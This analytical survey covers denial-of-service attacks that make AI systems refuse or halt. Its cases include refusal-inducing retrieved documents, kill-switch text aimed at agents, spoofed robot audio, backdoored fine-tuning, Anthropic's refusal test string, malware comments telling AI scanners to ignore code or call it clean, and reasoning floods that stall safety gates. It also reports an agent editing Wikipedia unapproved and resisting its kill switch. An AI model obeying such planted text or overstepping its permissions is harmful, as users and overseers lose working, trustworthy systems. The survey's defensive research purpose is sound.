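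Not all of these non-answers came from a tripped safety gate. The search aimed for one of three replies: that the documents lack the information, that an answer would be harmful, or that an answer would be misleading. Average success rates were 50%, 51% and 48%, respectively. But Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer as a success, and their search could end as soon as the model replied "I don't know". So the experiment shows that one document can stop a system from answering, but not how often the system refuses because of a safety concern.

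These blockers also read as gibberish, so a simple test of how well a language model predicts a text separates them from normal documents. They transferred poorly between models. A blocker made for one small model prevented answers to at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly against GPT-4o, they prevented answers to one question in ten.

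#### Using what models are trained to refuse

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits safety training. Planted text diverts the model from the user's question to a request that almost any safety-trained model will refuse, so the user gets no answer to a harmless question. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, the attack prevented answers to 79.3% of questions for GPT-4 and 97.1% for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's rate was only about 25% on the other two datasets.

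The trick has become less effective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated it on the same three datasets in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* and found that it blocked GPT-5.2's answers to at most 5.6% of questions.

Li and colleagues' own method works much better. The planted document is a plausible text, in the style of an encyclopedia or a legal notice, that makes answering the question look physically dangerous, biased or legally risky. It contains no instruction or criminal request. The attacker prepares it using their own model and never queries the target. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each dataset, again leaving out questions that a model couldn't answer without the attack. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% of them.

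A filter for planted instructions made little difference on two of the datasets and lowered the attack's success rate on the third to 76.0%. Averaged over all models and datasets, the attack succeeded 62.1% of the time with the filter on, compared with 37.1% for the best older method in each case.

Unlike the gibberish blockers, these documents transfer well between models. Those prepared on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of questions from one dataset. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of nine preparation models with nine targets, and the success rate never fell below 42%. They attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse in much the same categories. An engineer would call this a common-cause failure. Keeping a second vendor's model in reserve gives a company less protection than it seems to, because the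 same document may make both models refuse.

A second check for whether the refusal was justified barely helped either. It lowered GPT-5.2's rate on the first dataset only from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the planted document supplies the justification. Rewording the user's question lowered the rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one dataset but had almost no effect on the other two.

Li and colleagues also count any abstention as a success, which was a problem in the earlier study too. If a model reads that a record is sealed and replies that it can't determine the answer, that may be a sensible response to the evidence. Two older methods that they adapted from misinformation attacks, neither built around risk, still made GPT-5.2 abstain on 26% to 59% of questions, so part of the effect probably has nothing to do with safety training.

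A model can refuse a harmless question even without an attacker. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can cause such a refusal, depending on the subject, the amount of harmful text and the model. A medical or chemical archive could contain harmful text for legitimate reasons.

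### Web pages read by agents that act

The evidence on agents with tools is more limited and more mixed than the evidence on question-answering systems, which only read and write text. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for planted instructions, compares texts meant to make an agent give up with texts that order a specific malicious action. The first group, which included plain requests to stop, swear words and a warning that the content was illegal, worked less often. Some of these texts, such as a plain request to stop, would not trigger a safety gate anyway.

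*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) studies halting as a defense. Its benchmark measures whether website owners can stop a malicious agent by putting text on a page. It has 550 malicious tasks and 250 harmless ones, and has since been updated to include models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The text always appears on the second page the agent opens, so a failure to halt means that the agent read the text and carried on.

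They tested four kinds of text, including a legal warning and a text that an algorithm had optimised against several models. The texts halted agents only some of the time, and how often varied strongly between models. Every text also halted agents that were doing legitimate work. As Lee and colleagues recognise, a kill switch that halts every agent that reads it is a denial-of-service attack on ordinary users. Anyone who can write on a page can add such text, which causes a warranted trip when it halts a malicious agent and an induced trip when it halts a legitimate one.

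How exposed an agent is to these attacks depends on its design. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive web pages and its probe only attaches warnings, so a malicious page can directly stop the agent only by getting the model itself to refuse. An attacker might also try to steer the agent towards an action that the classifier would block, but that requires partly hijacking the agent first.

Some ways of halting an agent don't involve a safety gate. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (2024) describes phone-operating agents that halted because their software mistook text on the screen for the agent's own stop command, an ordinary programming error with an easy fix. Planted text can also delay a gate's verdict, without changing it, by making the gate reason at excessive length, as in *From Shield to Target* (2026).

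### A robot's microphone

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) study robots whose software transcribes sound and passes the text to a language model, along with a camera image and the current task. The model then chooses the next action. The robot should stop if somebody shouts that it must, but the model receives only a transcript of the sound, so it can't tell a person giving a real warning from a hidden loudspeaker.

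The attacker can only add short phrases to that transcript. They might use a hidden speaker, ultrasound that people can't hear, or a compromised transcription service, and the last of these could reach a whole fleet of robots at once. The attacker doesn't need to optimise the phrases or know anything about the model. Steinberg and Gal used fifteen ordinary safety phrases of one to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), some in English and some in Chinese. About half were orders to stop, and the rest warned of hazards such as smoke or a spill.

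The experiment tested four models that accept images: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each controlled a simulated household robot with 25 possible actions, in scenes made by an image generator. With no planted phrase, the undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. With one of the five most effective phrases, they stopped in 67.6% of trials on average, ranging from 45% for InternVL to 84% for Qwen.

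Success rates varied widely by phrase. Across all models and prompts, the most effective order to stop worked in 33.9% of trials, while a warning of a cracked beam worked in 1.7%. Most hazard warnings did poorly, presumably because the image showed no sign of the hazard. The most effective hazard warning was about an overheating motor, which a camera can't detect.

#### Different alarms from one loudspeaker

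Repeating a phrase didn't reliably help the attacker, but adding a different one did:

| Phrases in the transcript | Gemini | InternVL | Qwen | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 59.4% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. The models' written reasoning fits this. In trials with varied phrases, 63% of the explanations for stopping cited at least two types of signal, compared with 46% in trials with repeated phrases. Mixing an order to stop with a hazard warning also worked somewhat better than combining two orders to stop (31.3% against 28.0%). These differences are modest, so Steinberg and Gal are right to call their explanation a hypothesis.

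The paper also overstates the advantage of using different phrases. It describes two different phrases as two to eight times as effective as a repeated one, but its comparison of the four models gives ratios of 1.0 to 2.0 for two phrases and 1.2 to 2.7 for three.

Three alarms played through one loudspeaker have a single cause, just as one welding flame can set off every flame detector that has it in view, but the model cannot detect that the alarms share a source.

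#### Six defences

Steinberg and Gal speak of seven defence prompts, though one of them is the undefended baseline. They tested each for hard stops and for any disruption, which includes calling a human for no reason and pausing to acknowledge the warning instead of working. These are averages over the four models for the five strongest phrases:

| Instruction to the robot | Hard stops | Any disruption |
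|---|---|---|
| None; audio is trusted | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but never stop on audio alone | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore safety signals from audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three consistent signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

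The voice rule has little effect because a transcript doesn't contain a voice. The rule requiring three signals does best on hard stops, but an attacker could get around it by playing three phrases.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not prevent it. The clearest case is Qwen, whose hard stops fell from 84% to 10% under the instruction to ignore audio. In another 88% of trials, however, it stopped to acknowledge the warning, often while explaining that it would not act on it. Gemini never made a hard stop under the three-signal rule but was still disrupted in 39% of trials.

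This conclusion is too general. For the three models other than Qwen, the instruction to ignore audio reduced total disruption from 64% to 22%, and the three-signal rule reduced GPT-5-Nano's from 70% to 5%. Steinberg and Gal put the attack's net contribution to Qwen's disruption at only 31.5 of 98 percentage points. With that prompt, Qwen must therefore have stalled in about two thirds of trials when nobody was attacking it, and the defence itself caused most of those false trips.

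In longer tests of four turns, the instruction to ignore audio again nearly eliminated hard stops, but attacks still disrupted 31% to 79% of the turns they targeted, depending on the model. Steinberg and Gal also report that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective, but that increase depends on which phrases the single-decision figure includes. Qwen stopped on 87.0% of attacked turns in conversation, compared with 28.2% in single decisions across all fifteen phrases and 84% with the five strongest.

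A robot that ignores audio also ignores real warnings. When told to ignore audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine spoken hazards. The instruction may not have reduced their responses much, since hazard phrases stopped the robots in only about 2% to 11% of trials across all seven prompts. Even so, if a false alarm and a true one produce the same transcript, and the camera can't show which is real, no instruction about how to read the transcript can separate them. The system needs to identify where the sound came from or check the motor's temperature itself.

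#### Three ways to route the operator's voice

The last variable was how the operator's commands arrived. In the first mode, the operator and the surroundings shared an audio stream. In the second, the software labeled each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator typed and only the surroundings came in as audio. Pooled over all phrases and prompts, the attack worked in 4.9% to 14.0% of trials in the first two modes and 2.2% to 3.9% in the third.

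That may be a reason to give operators a separate channel, but the study is inconsistent about what it compared, and the two readings suggest different remedies. Steinberg and Gal define the third mode so that the planted phrase is still audio, but in their discussion they treat it as part of the operator's typed message and conclude that models trust audio more than text.

The experiments were simulated at the level of the model's decisions, with no physical robot or loudspeaker. Steinberg and Gal concede that someone close enough to play a sound could also unplug the robot or stand in its way. The attack through a compromised transcription service is more serious because it works from a distance.

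### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter training data can make a model refuse harmless requests without planting anything in each one. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune its models, or train them further, on a small set of harmless requests paired with refusals. After training on ten such examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless test requests.

They also built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase is present. Using twenty examples, they taught the model to refuse requests that contained the phrase and answer others normally. GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests with the phrase. The phrase can be an innocent remark that looks natural in any template, so a person checking the template would have no reason to remove it.

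GPT-4o again resisted much better, refusing 2.3% of requests after the simple attack and 12.5% with the backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues used very few examples, and an attacker could use more. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process or a victim who downloads a malicious dataset. A developer who tests the model on ordinary requests would notice the simple attack almost immediately, but probably not the backdoor.

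An attacker who poisons an agent's training data can disable the agent without causing a refusal. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes poisoned coding agents that run an endless program when they encounter a trigger. The agent becomes unavailable without tripping a gate, so counting refusals would not reveal the attack.

### Is this easier than a jailbreak?

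An agent with several safety gates, any of which can block an action, is probably easier to halt than to jailbreak. A jailbreaker has to get a harmful request past every gate and still receive a useful result, while an attacker who wants a halt has to trip only one. Each added gate therefore makes jailbreaking harder and halting easier. For example, suppose an agent has three independent gates, and an attacker has a 20% chance of fooling each one, whether into passing a harmful action or blocking a harmless one. The attacker then has a 0.8% chance of getting a harmful action past all three and a 49% chance of tripping at least one.

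The figures are invented, real gates are not independent, and some gates cannot block on their own. Claude Code's classifier, for example, blocks only if both of its stages agree, so an attacker would have to fool both.

The measurements partly support the claim that stopping an agent is easier than hijacking it. Li and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 69% to 95% of questions, whereas Trajectory Labs' hijacking attempts succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 Sol about 19% of the time. But the models and tasks were different, and Li and colleagues refined each document over many attempts before using it. The *AgentDojo* comparison is fairer because it ran both kinds of attack on the same agents, and there the attempts to stop the agent were less successful. However, that result is from 2024 and used simple texts. For now, the claim seems right for question-answering systems and small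 classifiers but is unproven for agents with tools.

Safety training itself may make the attack easier, because a model that learns to catch more harmful requests also learns to refuse more harmless ones. One explanation, from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusal. The paper found that the harmless requests the model refused were closer to such wording in its internal representation than the ones it answered.

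Results from classifiers suggest the same. The white-box attack's average success rate across seven settings rose from 75.5% on the first Llama Guard to 89.5% on the second and 93.2% on the third. However, Meta changed other things between versions besides the safety training, including the underlying model. Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores are easier to stop from answering, but their evidence comes mainly from three models. The one rated most trustworthy was also the most vulnerable, which would happen by chance one time in three.

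The most direct test is evidence against the claim. Steinberg and Gal repeated the robot experiment with a version of Qwen3-VL from which someone had removed the internal features associated with safety training. The attack succeeded in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal model. They conclude that the robot stops because models follow instructions, a tendency that safety training reinforces but doesn't create. However, the result comes from one model, and the edited version was badly damaged, with disruptions in 65% to 95% of trials even without an attack. Refusing a criminal request and stopping for a shouted warning may also be separate behaviors, so removing one might not affect the other.

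Newer models mostly ignore garbled strings and out-of-place criminal requests, both of which worked well on older ones. A believable reason to refuse or halt still works, and a model that understands its documents better may be more easily persuaded by one.

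## Have attackers caused refusals outside the laboratory?

Yes, although in the best-documented case of a planted trigger stopping an agent at work, a Wikipedia editor planted it, not a criminal. Malware authors have planted text to make AI scanners refuse, and researchers have reproduced some of those refusals. Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because of such a refusal.

Each case needs separate evidence that someone planted a trigger, that the trigger stopped a system, and that whoever planted it gained something.

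| Case | Planted on purpose? | Stopped a system? | Helped whoever planted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test string on a personal blog | Yes | Yes, in the blogger's own test | Not known |
| The same string on a Wikipedia talk page, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, an agent in normal use | For a few days at most |
| Weapons text in a software worm, June 2026 | Yes | Only in researchers' tests | No known case |
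| Nuclear-weapon request in malware aimed at Ukraine, August 2026 | Yes | No report of it | No known case |
| Bioweapon names in a browser-tracking script, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, an analyst's AI model | Barely, since another model did the job |

### A test string that anyone could use

Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier trips, the answer stops, and the developer's software receives the label "refusal" with no message to show the user. Software that doesn't handle this may display only half a sentence. In 2025, Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore included a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that triggered the refusal, so that developers could test their software without writing a dangerous request.

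The string was meant for testing, but anyone who could get text in front of the model could use it to trigger a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists several ways to deliver it, including form fields, documents that a system looks up, error logs and group chats. Frichette blames applications that mix untrusted text into their prompts, not Claude itself.

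One copy of the string could block a conversation indefinitely. A model keeps no record of earlier turns, so the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the string was anywhere in that history, the classifier tripped again, even if the new message was harmless. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue until they removed the turn that caused them. Where software stored and replayed conversations automatically, one poisoned entry could therefore keep a service down until someone found it.

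Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, points out that the string could also suppress an audit. If a company has a model assess a document that contains the string, the run ends before any checks happen, and the record may look like a normal completion. Olejnik gives no example of anyone doing this. Frichette lists malware among the places where the technique has appeared, but doesn't say whether it stopped anything there.

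### Keeping Claude off a blog

A blogger who writes as Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal site after receiving a lot of spam written by language models. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page, Claude's app paused the chat with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it.

In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag that marks computer code, not in ordinary paragraphs. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again, so Aphyr expected a newly added string to take a few days to work.

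Aphyr doesn't report whether the spam declined. It may not have, because spammers can read the blog without Claude, and other companies' models would not respond to Anthropic's string. The string also stopped ordinary readers from using Claude to summarise posts.

### An agent stopped by its talk page

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account then confirmed it was an agent built on Claude. An editor posted the test string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account.

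The silence proves little by itself, since the block came soon afterwards. In a post on its own blog, *The Refusal String Attack*, the agent reports that its session ended without an error message every time its scheduled program fetched the talk page. The logs showed usage-policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so its operator removed the Wikipedia task. That didn't fix the problem, probably because the string was already in the saved context from earlier runs.

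Finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The operator then cleared the saved context and changed the software to replace the string before the model read it. If the account is accurate, one comment on a talk page disabled an agent even after it had stopped visiting Wikipedia, which makes this a spurious shutdown and not just a spurious trip.

Less than a week after the block, the agent was answering questions on its talk page again, which Wikipedia normally allows blocked users to do. An editor reposted the string, with no effect. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) mentions both postings and says the string doesn't affect its responses. That contradicts the account of the twelve hours, unless the statement covers only the period after the fix.

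The Wikipedian's account supports that reading. An editor searched the public record of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. An operator would have had little reason to filter out a string that did nothing. The code record matters because an agent's report on its own failures is weak evidence, and some editors suspected that a human was pretending to be an agent.

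The editor who posted the string got a few days of quiet, but the formal block would have kept the agent out of Wikipedia's articles anyway, so the string did little more than cause trouble for the operator.

### What changed in May

Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, so any copies left on blogs and talk pages stopped triggering refusals in Claude. The string also no longer appears in *Streaming refusals*, a later version of Anthropic's developer page.

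The conditions that made the string so disruptive remain. In the current *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic still tells developers that refusals will continue until they reset the conversation. It also explains that software receives a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. This matches the agent's description of sessions that stopped working without an error.

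Someone who wants to stop Claude now needs text that trips a real classifier. Such text is less reliable than the test string, but it can work on several companies' models. Anthropic could switch off the test string, but this weakness is much harder to remove because Anthropic still has to block requests for biological weapons.

### Weapons text in a software worm

In June 2026, security companies reported on a worm with versions named Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. It spreads through npm and PyPI, public registries where programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. The worm steals passwords and access tokens from developers' machines and uses some of them to publish more infected packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected releases of 143 packages.

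In the newer Python packages, the main malicious file opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text meant to set off safety policies. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so the text could only affect something that read the file as text, such as a language model checking the package for malware. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says the text was about nuclear and biological weapons, but adds no tests to Socket's findings.

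Cohen (2026), writing for the software company JFrog, analyses a related npm package in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. The harmful part was a large block of scrambled text that the program decoded and ran. A model would probably flag this text as suspicious even without decoding it, so the attacker had a reason to keep the model from reaching it.

Earlier malware was written to persuade scanners that a file was safe. Cohen argues that this sample was meant to produce no verdict at all, because its opening text only resembled material that a model should refuse and included no request for a clean report.

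StepSecurity, another security company, describes the comment differently, as instructions for any AI model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a safe report. It is hard to attribute the disagreement to different samples, because Socket and StepSecurity both list the same infected release of a package called ensmallen. The comment may have contained both kinds of text, since Socket mentions fake instructions as well as policy-triggering content.

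If a scanner obeys an instruction to report a file as clean, the attacker has hijacked the scanner. The attack counts as an induced trip only if the scanner refuses to continue.

#### One file, several models

JFrog gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: in a chatbot, directly through an API, inside Claude Code, and on a local computer.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
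| Claude, in every setup | Blocked |
| Gemini through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen | Found the malware and the planted text |

The planted text had not fooled the blocked models. Cohen describes watching them correctly identify the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text too, before a separate filter replaced their answers with refusals. Without the filter, these models would have delivered a useful malware report, so the stops were false trips by the standard used for the invoice case.

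Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a filter was applied before the analysis, not on how capable the model was. The two Gemini results support this, as the same model got different results in different products. Cohen's conclusion explains the other results less well, because a model can also pass when its filter happens not to react to this particular text, and JFrog tested only one file. Cohen also cautions that results will change as companies adjust their filters.

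JFrog reports which setups blocked the file, but not how many times it tested each one. Its finding that every Claude setup blocked the file therefore doesn't establish a 100% refusal rate. The test also doesn't show whether the same setups would have blocked a slightly different text.

#### Which scanners are exposed

The vulnerable scanners are those that send the raw file to a language model first and treat "no answer" as "nothing found". When the model's filter blocks the answer (failing closed), the scanner lets the package through (failing open). Socket calls such systems "naive LLM-first triage".

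Cohen notes that if a scanner submits the whole file at once, a trigger at the end works as well as one at the beginning. Position can matter when an agent reads the file piece by piece, because the agent may stop at a trigger in the first hundred lines, before it has seen any of the malicious code.

Conventional detection was unaffected because it doesn't interpret the meaning of the comment. Some tools search for known patterns of characters. Others measure how random a block of text looks, which exposes scrambled code, or run the program in isolation and record what it does. Cohen lists three warning signs in the npm package that require no AI:

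- It ran a program as soon as somebody installed it, although it was supposed to contain nothing but type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run.
- Its main file decoded and ran a large scrambled string.
- It depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no obvious reason.

The planted text is a warning sign too, as an ordinary package has no reason to address an AI scanner about weapons.

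The worm spread, but this isn't evidence that the text worked, because the infected packages ran whether or not a scanner had looked at them. Some ran on installation and others when a program loaded them. Socket's AI scanner caught one of the packages, but that release lacked the file with the planted comment, so the detection doesn't show that the scanner could resist the comment. None of these reports identifies a victim whose scanner refused and then let the worm in.

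### A nuclear-weapon request in Ukraine

The security company ESET found a simpler version of the trick, which it named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a group that ESET describes as Russia-aligned, put a request for help with building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a malicious script. The script was designed to download MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to install further malware.

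Markovic (2026) reported the finding on August 31 in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. Markovic writes that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors, and that researchers have seen it pass targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. So the method is no longer limited to criminals who want passwords.

ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible, because in other recent attacks the group also checked for well-known analysis programs such as Wireshark. But adding a comment to a script takes almost no effort, so the group may have included it just in case. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports don't name any model or security product that the comment defeated.

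ESET mentions a related trick in which the main file of an npm package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious code. If that works, the scan fails without a refusal, so the trick doesn't depend on a safety gate.

### The only published rate

The rate at which planted text makes AI scanners refuse real malware is unknown. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) provides the nearest figure. In this study, Cisco Talos analysed 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text written for AI analysts. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

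That figure covers both attempts to win a clean verdict and attempts to cause a refusal, so it isn't a refusal rate. It also describes the best techniques, and a typical one presumably did worse. Success in a test doesn't show that an attack would work on a real target, which may have other defences.

The same analysis shows that attackers copy methods with little evidence that they work, so a trick's spread among malware authors is a poor guide to its effectiveness. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, had a comment telling AI systems that there was no need to analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, though the script contained no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four separate actors.

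### Site owners who want agents to stop

Some people plant refusal triggers defensively. Aphyr wanted to discourage spammers, and the Wikipedia editor wanted to stop an unapproved bot. One of Aphyr's readers asked whether the string could be placed in code repositories to make Claude refuse to work on them, and Aphyr thought it probably could.

A more elaborate example appeared after Anthropic disabled the string. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, veritas (2026) describes crawling 10,000 websites to collect browser-fingerprinting scripts, which identify a visitor's browser by small differences in how it draws an image. Websites use them to recognise returning visitors and detect bots. One script's functions had names about lethal doses of ricin in a water supply, although the code had nothing to do with poison.

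veritas suspected that the names were there to stop people from using AI to work out how the script functioned, and told OpenAI's Astra model so. Astra refused anyway, citing the risks of biological research, and a setting called Daybreak Blue gave the same result. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did the job.

The script also contained a string of invisible characters that decoded to a fake order to suspend all safety rules and give instructions for cyberattacks, biological weapons and drug use, among other things. References to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests followed, probably to trip the political filters of Chinese models, but they did not do so with GLM-5.3.

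Another part of the script looked like malware that reads password files, and veritas considers it apparently malicious. But it may well be more bait, because the code shown discards whatever it reads and tries to download a program from an address that exists only on private networks.

These refusals also weaken Cohen's explanation of the JFrog results. ChatGPT read the worm's file to the end in June, but in October an OpenAI model refused a script with similar bait. The comparison is rough because the models and texts were different, but it suggests that reading one planted text without refusing is weak evidence that a model will do the same with the next.

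The anti-bot scripts induce trips just as the malware does. Only the motive differs, and the gate cannot check it. If a provider trains its models to ignore weapons talk in a worm, they will also ignore it in an anti-bot script, so improving malware analysis this way weakens site owners' deterrent.

The two sides also disagree about who the attacker is. Before Wikipedia's administrators took away its access to the talk page, TomWikiAssist complained there that the kill switch was targeted interference with a contributor. The editors saw the agent as the intruder and could claim to be defending Wikipedia, whereas malware authors have no comparable claim.

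## What can an attacker gain from what happens after the stop?

An attacker can sometimes gain more from the response to a trip than from the trip itself. When a safety gate trips or gives no verdict, the system may escalate by waiting and then applying a default, handing the request to a weaker model, asking a person, locking out or reporting the user, or explaining why it stopped. Anyone who can cause trips can also choose when an escalation starts.

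| What follows the trip | What an attacker may gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | An unreviewed action or a stalled agent | Experiments |
| A switch to a weaker model | An easier target | Argument, plus experiments on a similar attack |
| Human review | Delay and careless approval | Experiments and accident reports on overload, but only argument for a deliberate flood |
| A lockout or report | Harm to the user | Argument, plus one report of a lockout that no outsider is known to have caused |
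| An explanation | Information | Tests and a report by security companies |

### A gate that keeps reasoning

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked gates in which a language model reasons in writing about each proposed action before allowing or blocking it. The attacker plants text in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the gate reads it too. Because the text imitates the gate's procedure for assessing risk, the gate treats it as more work to do and may write for pages before it reaches a verdict, and the agent can't act until it does.

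Across eight models, the planted text made gates produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. Six older methods, some of which distract a model with a long puzzle, increased output to at most 1.2 times the usual amount on the one model where Zhou and colleagues compared them. The attacker needs no access to the target, because texts developed on one small open model also worked on the other seven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash.

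The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In one test, a supervising agent gave work to four others that shared a single gate. One agent working with planted text kept the gate busy for more than 12 minutes. The others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3%.

Text planted in a tool's output increased the delay before a verdict about tenfold on average and 106-fold at most. On legal tasks, the gate produced only 1.3 times as many tokens. The result for desktop agents, 18 times as many tokens, is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do, because Zhou and colleagues forced the gate's model to keep writing after it would normally have stopped. An attacker would need control of the server that runs the gate to do this, and their own description of the attacker rules that out.

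They also group Claude Code with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent in which one model both chooses actions and rates their risk. In OpenHands, text planted in a project's README file made the model produce about 26 times as much reasoning on average. Some planted texts also made the model rate harmless actions as medium or high risk, which is an ordinary induced trip. But Anthropic uses a separate classifier that never receives file contents, so a README can't reach it directly.

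### Allow or block when time runs out

A time limit is the obvious protection against endless reasoning. Whoever sets it must also decide whether the gate fails open or closed when time runs out.

Zhou and colleagues tested both on a small shopping site they built. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted ten tasks, such as searching for a product or checking out, while hidden text on the pages slowed its gate. The time limit was 30 seconds.

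| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per action |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds |
| Attack, timeout allows the action | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds |
| Attack, timeout blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds |

The gate blocked 34 of 55 actions when set to fail closed. When it was set to fail open, 17 checks timed out, 10 of them during a single checkout in which the agent filled in payment details and placed the order.

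Ten tasks can show that an effect is possible but are too few to show how often it happens. A score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 81%, and 3 out of 10 with one between about 7% and 65%, so the differences between 3, 5 and 6 could easily be chance. The score of 6 is only one task above the baseline. Zhou and colleagues say that skipping the confused gate helped because it had been blocking legitimate actions, which may be true.

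The timeout counts are more reliable because no check timed out without the attack, while 34 did in the fail-closed condition. But they come from one site, and the actions within a task depend on each other. The average delay of 57.5 seconds per action is also hard to reconcile with a 30-second limit.

The shopping test also doesn't show a harmful action getting through. Checking out was one of the agent's assigned tasks, so the user wanted the unreviewed purchase. Zhou and colleagues write that in the test with the shared gate, an exhausted gate passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. But they give no count, and they call such a bypass only "plausible" when describing that test. It is easy to believe that a harmful action could go unreviewed in the same way. Malware scanners that treat a missing verdict as a clean one have the same weakness.

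#### Does any fixed timeout lose?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that with any fixed timeout, the attacker wins whichever default the defender chooses. They tested only one time limit, but a different one probably wouldn't have helped the defender. A shorter limit reduces waiting, but a fail-closed gate still blocks every action whose check exceeds the limit.

The word "wins" is the weak part of the claim, because it is accurate only if the attacker is happy with either result. A thief who wants the agent to send money gains nothing when the gate blocks the payment, and someone trying to stop purchases gains nothing if the gate allows them. A site owner can already stop purchases on their own site by taking down the checkout page. Denial of service is worth more to someone who can write on another person's page, for instance in a product review, or whose text can slow down a gate that other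 people share.

The claim also assumes one default for every action. A system could allow a product search when time runs out but hold a payment. An attacker would then cause some unreviewed searches and late payments, a nuisance but much less harmful than either result in the test. So the claim holds for a gate that reads untrusted text and applies the same default to every action, but not for timeouts in general.

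Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable gates fare worse because they follow the planted procedure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. One planted text slowed a gate running on GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 and a gate running on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, by a factor of only 6.9.

### Switching to an easier target

Some systems, including Claude Fable 5, respond to a trip by passing the request to a weaker model. A user who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from this, since Anthropic deliberately passes such requests to a model that is less able to help.

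Anthropic warns in its help pages that the checks cover everything Fable reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so content the user never typed can cause a block. In principle, someone attacking the user could plant one text that forces the switch and another that hijacks the replacement model.

The closest experiments concern routers, which send easy requests to a cheap, weaker model and hard ones to an expensive, stronger model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that when requests are forced to the weaker model, the answers may get worse and the model may comply with harmful requests that the stronger one would have refused. *False Floors* (2026) models an attacker who pushes a chosen share of requests to the weaker model. It assumes the attacker can do this because, in earlier experiments, a trigger placed before a query changed the router's decision. Those routers aren't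 safety gates, so the case that an attacker could force a downgrade by tripping a gate rests on analogy.

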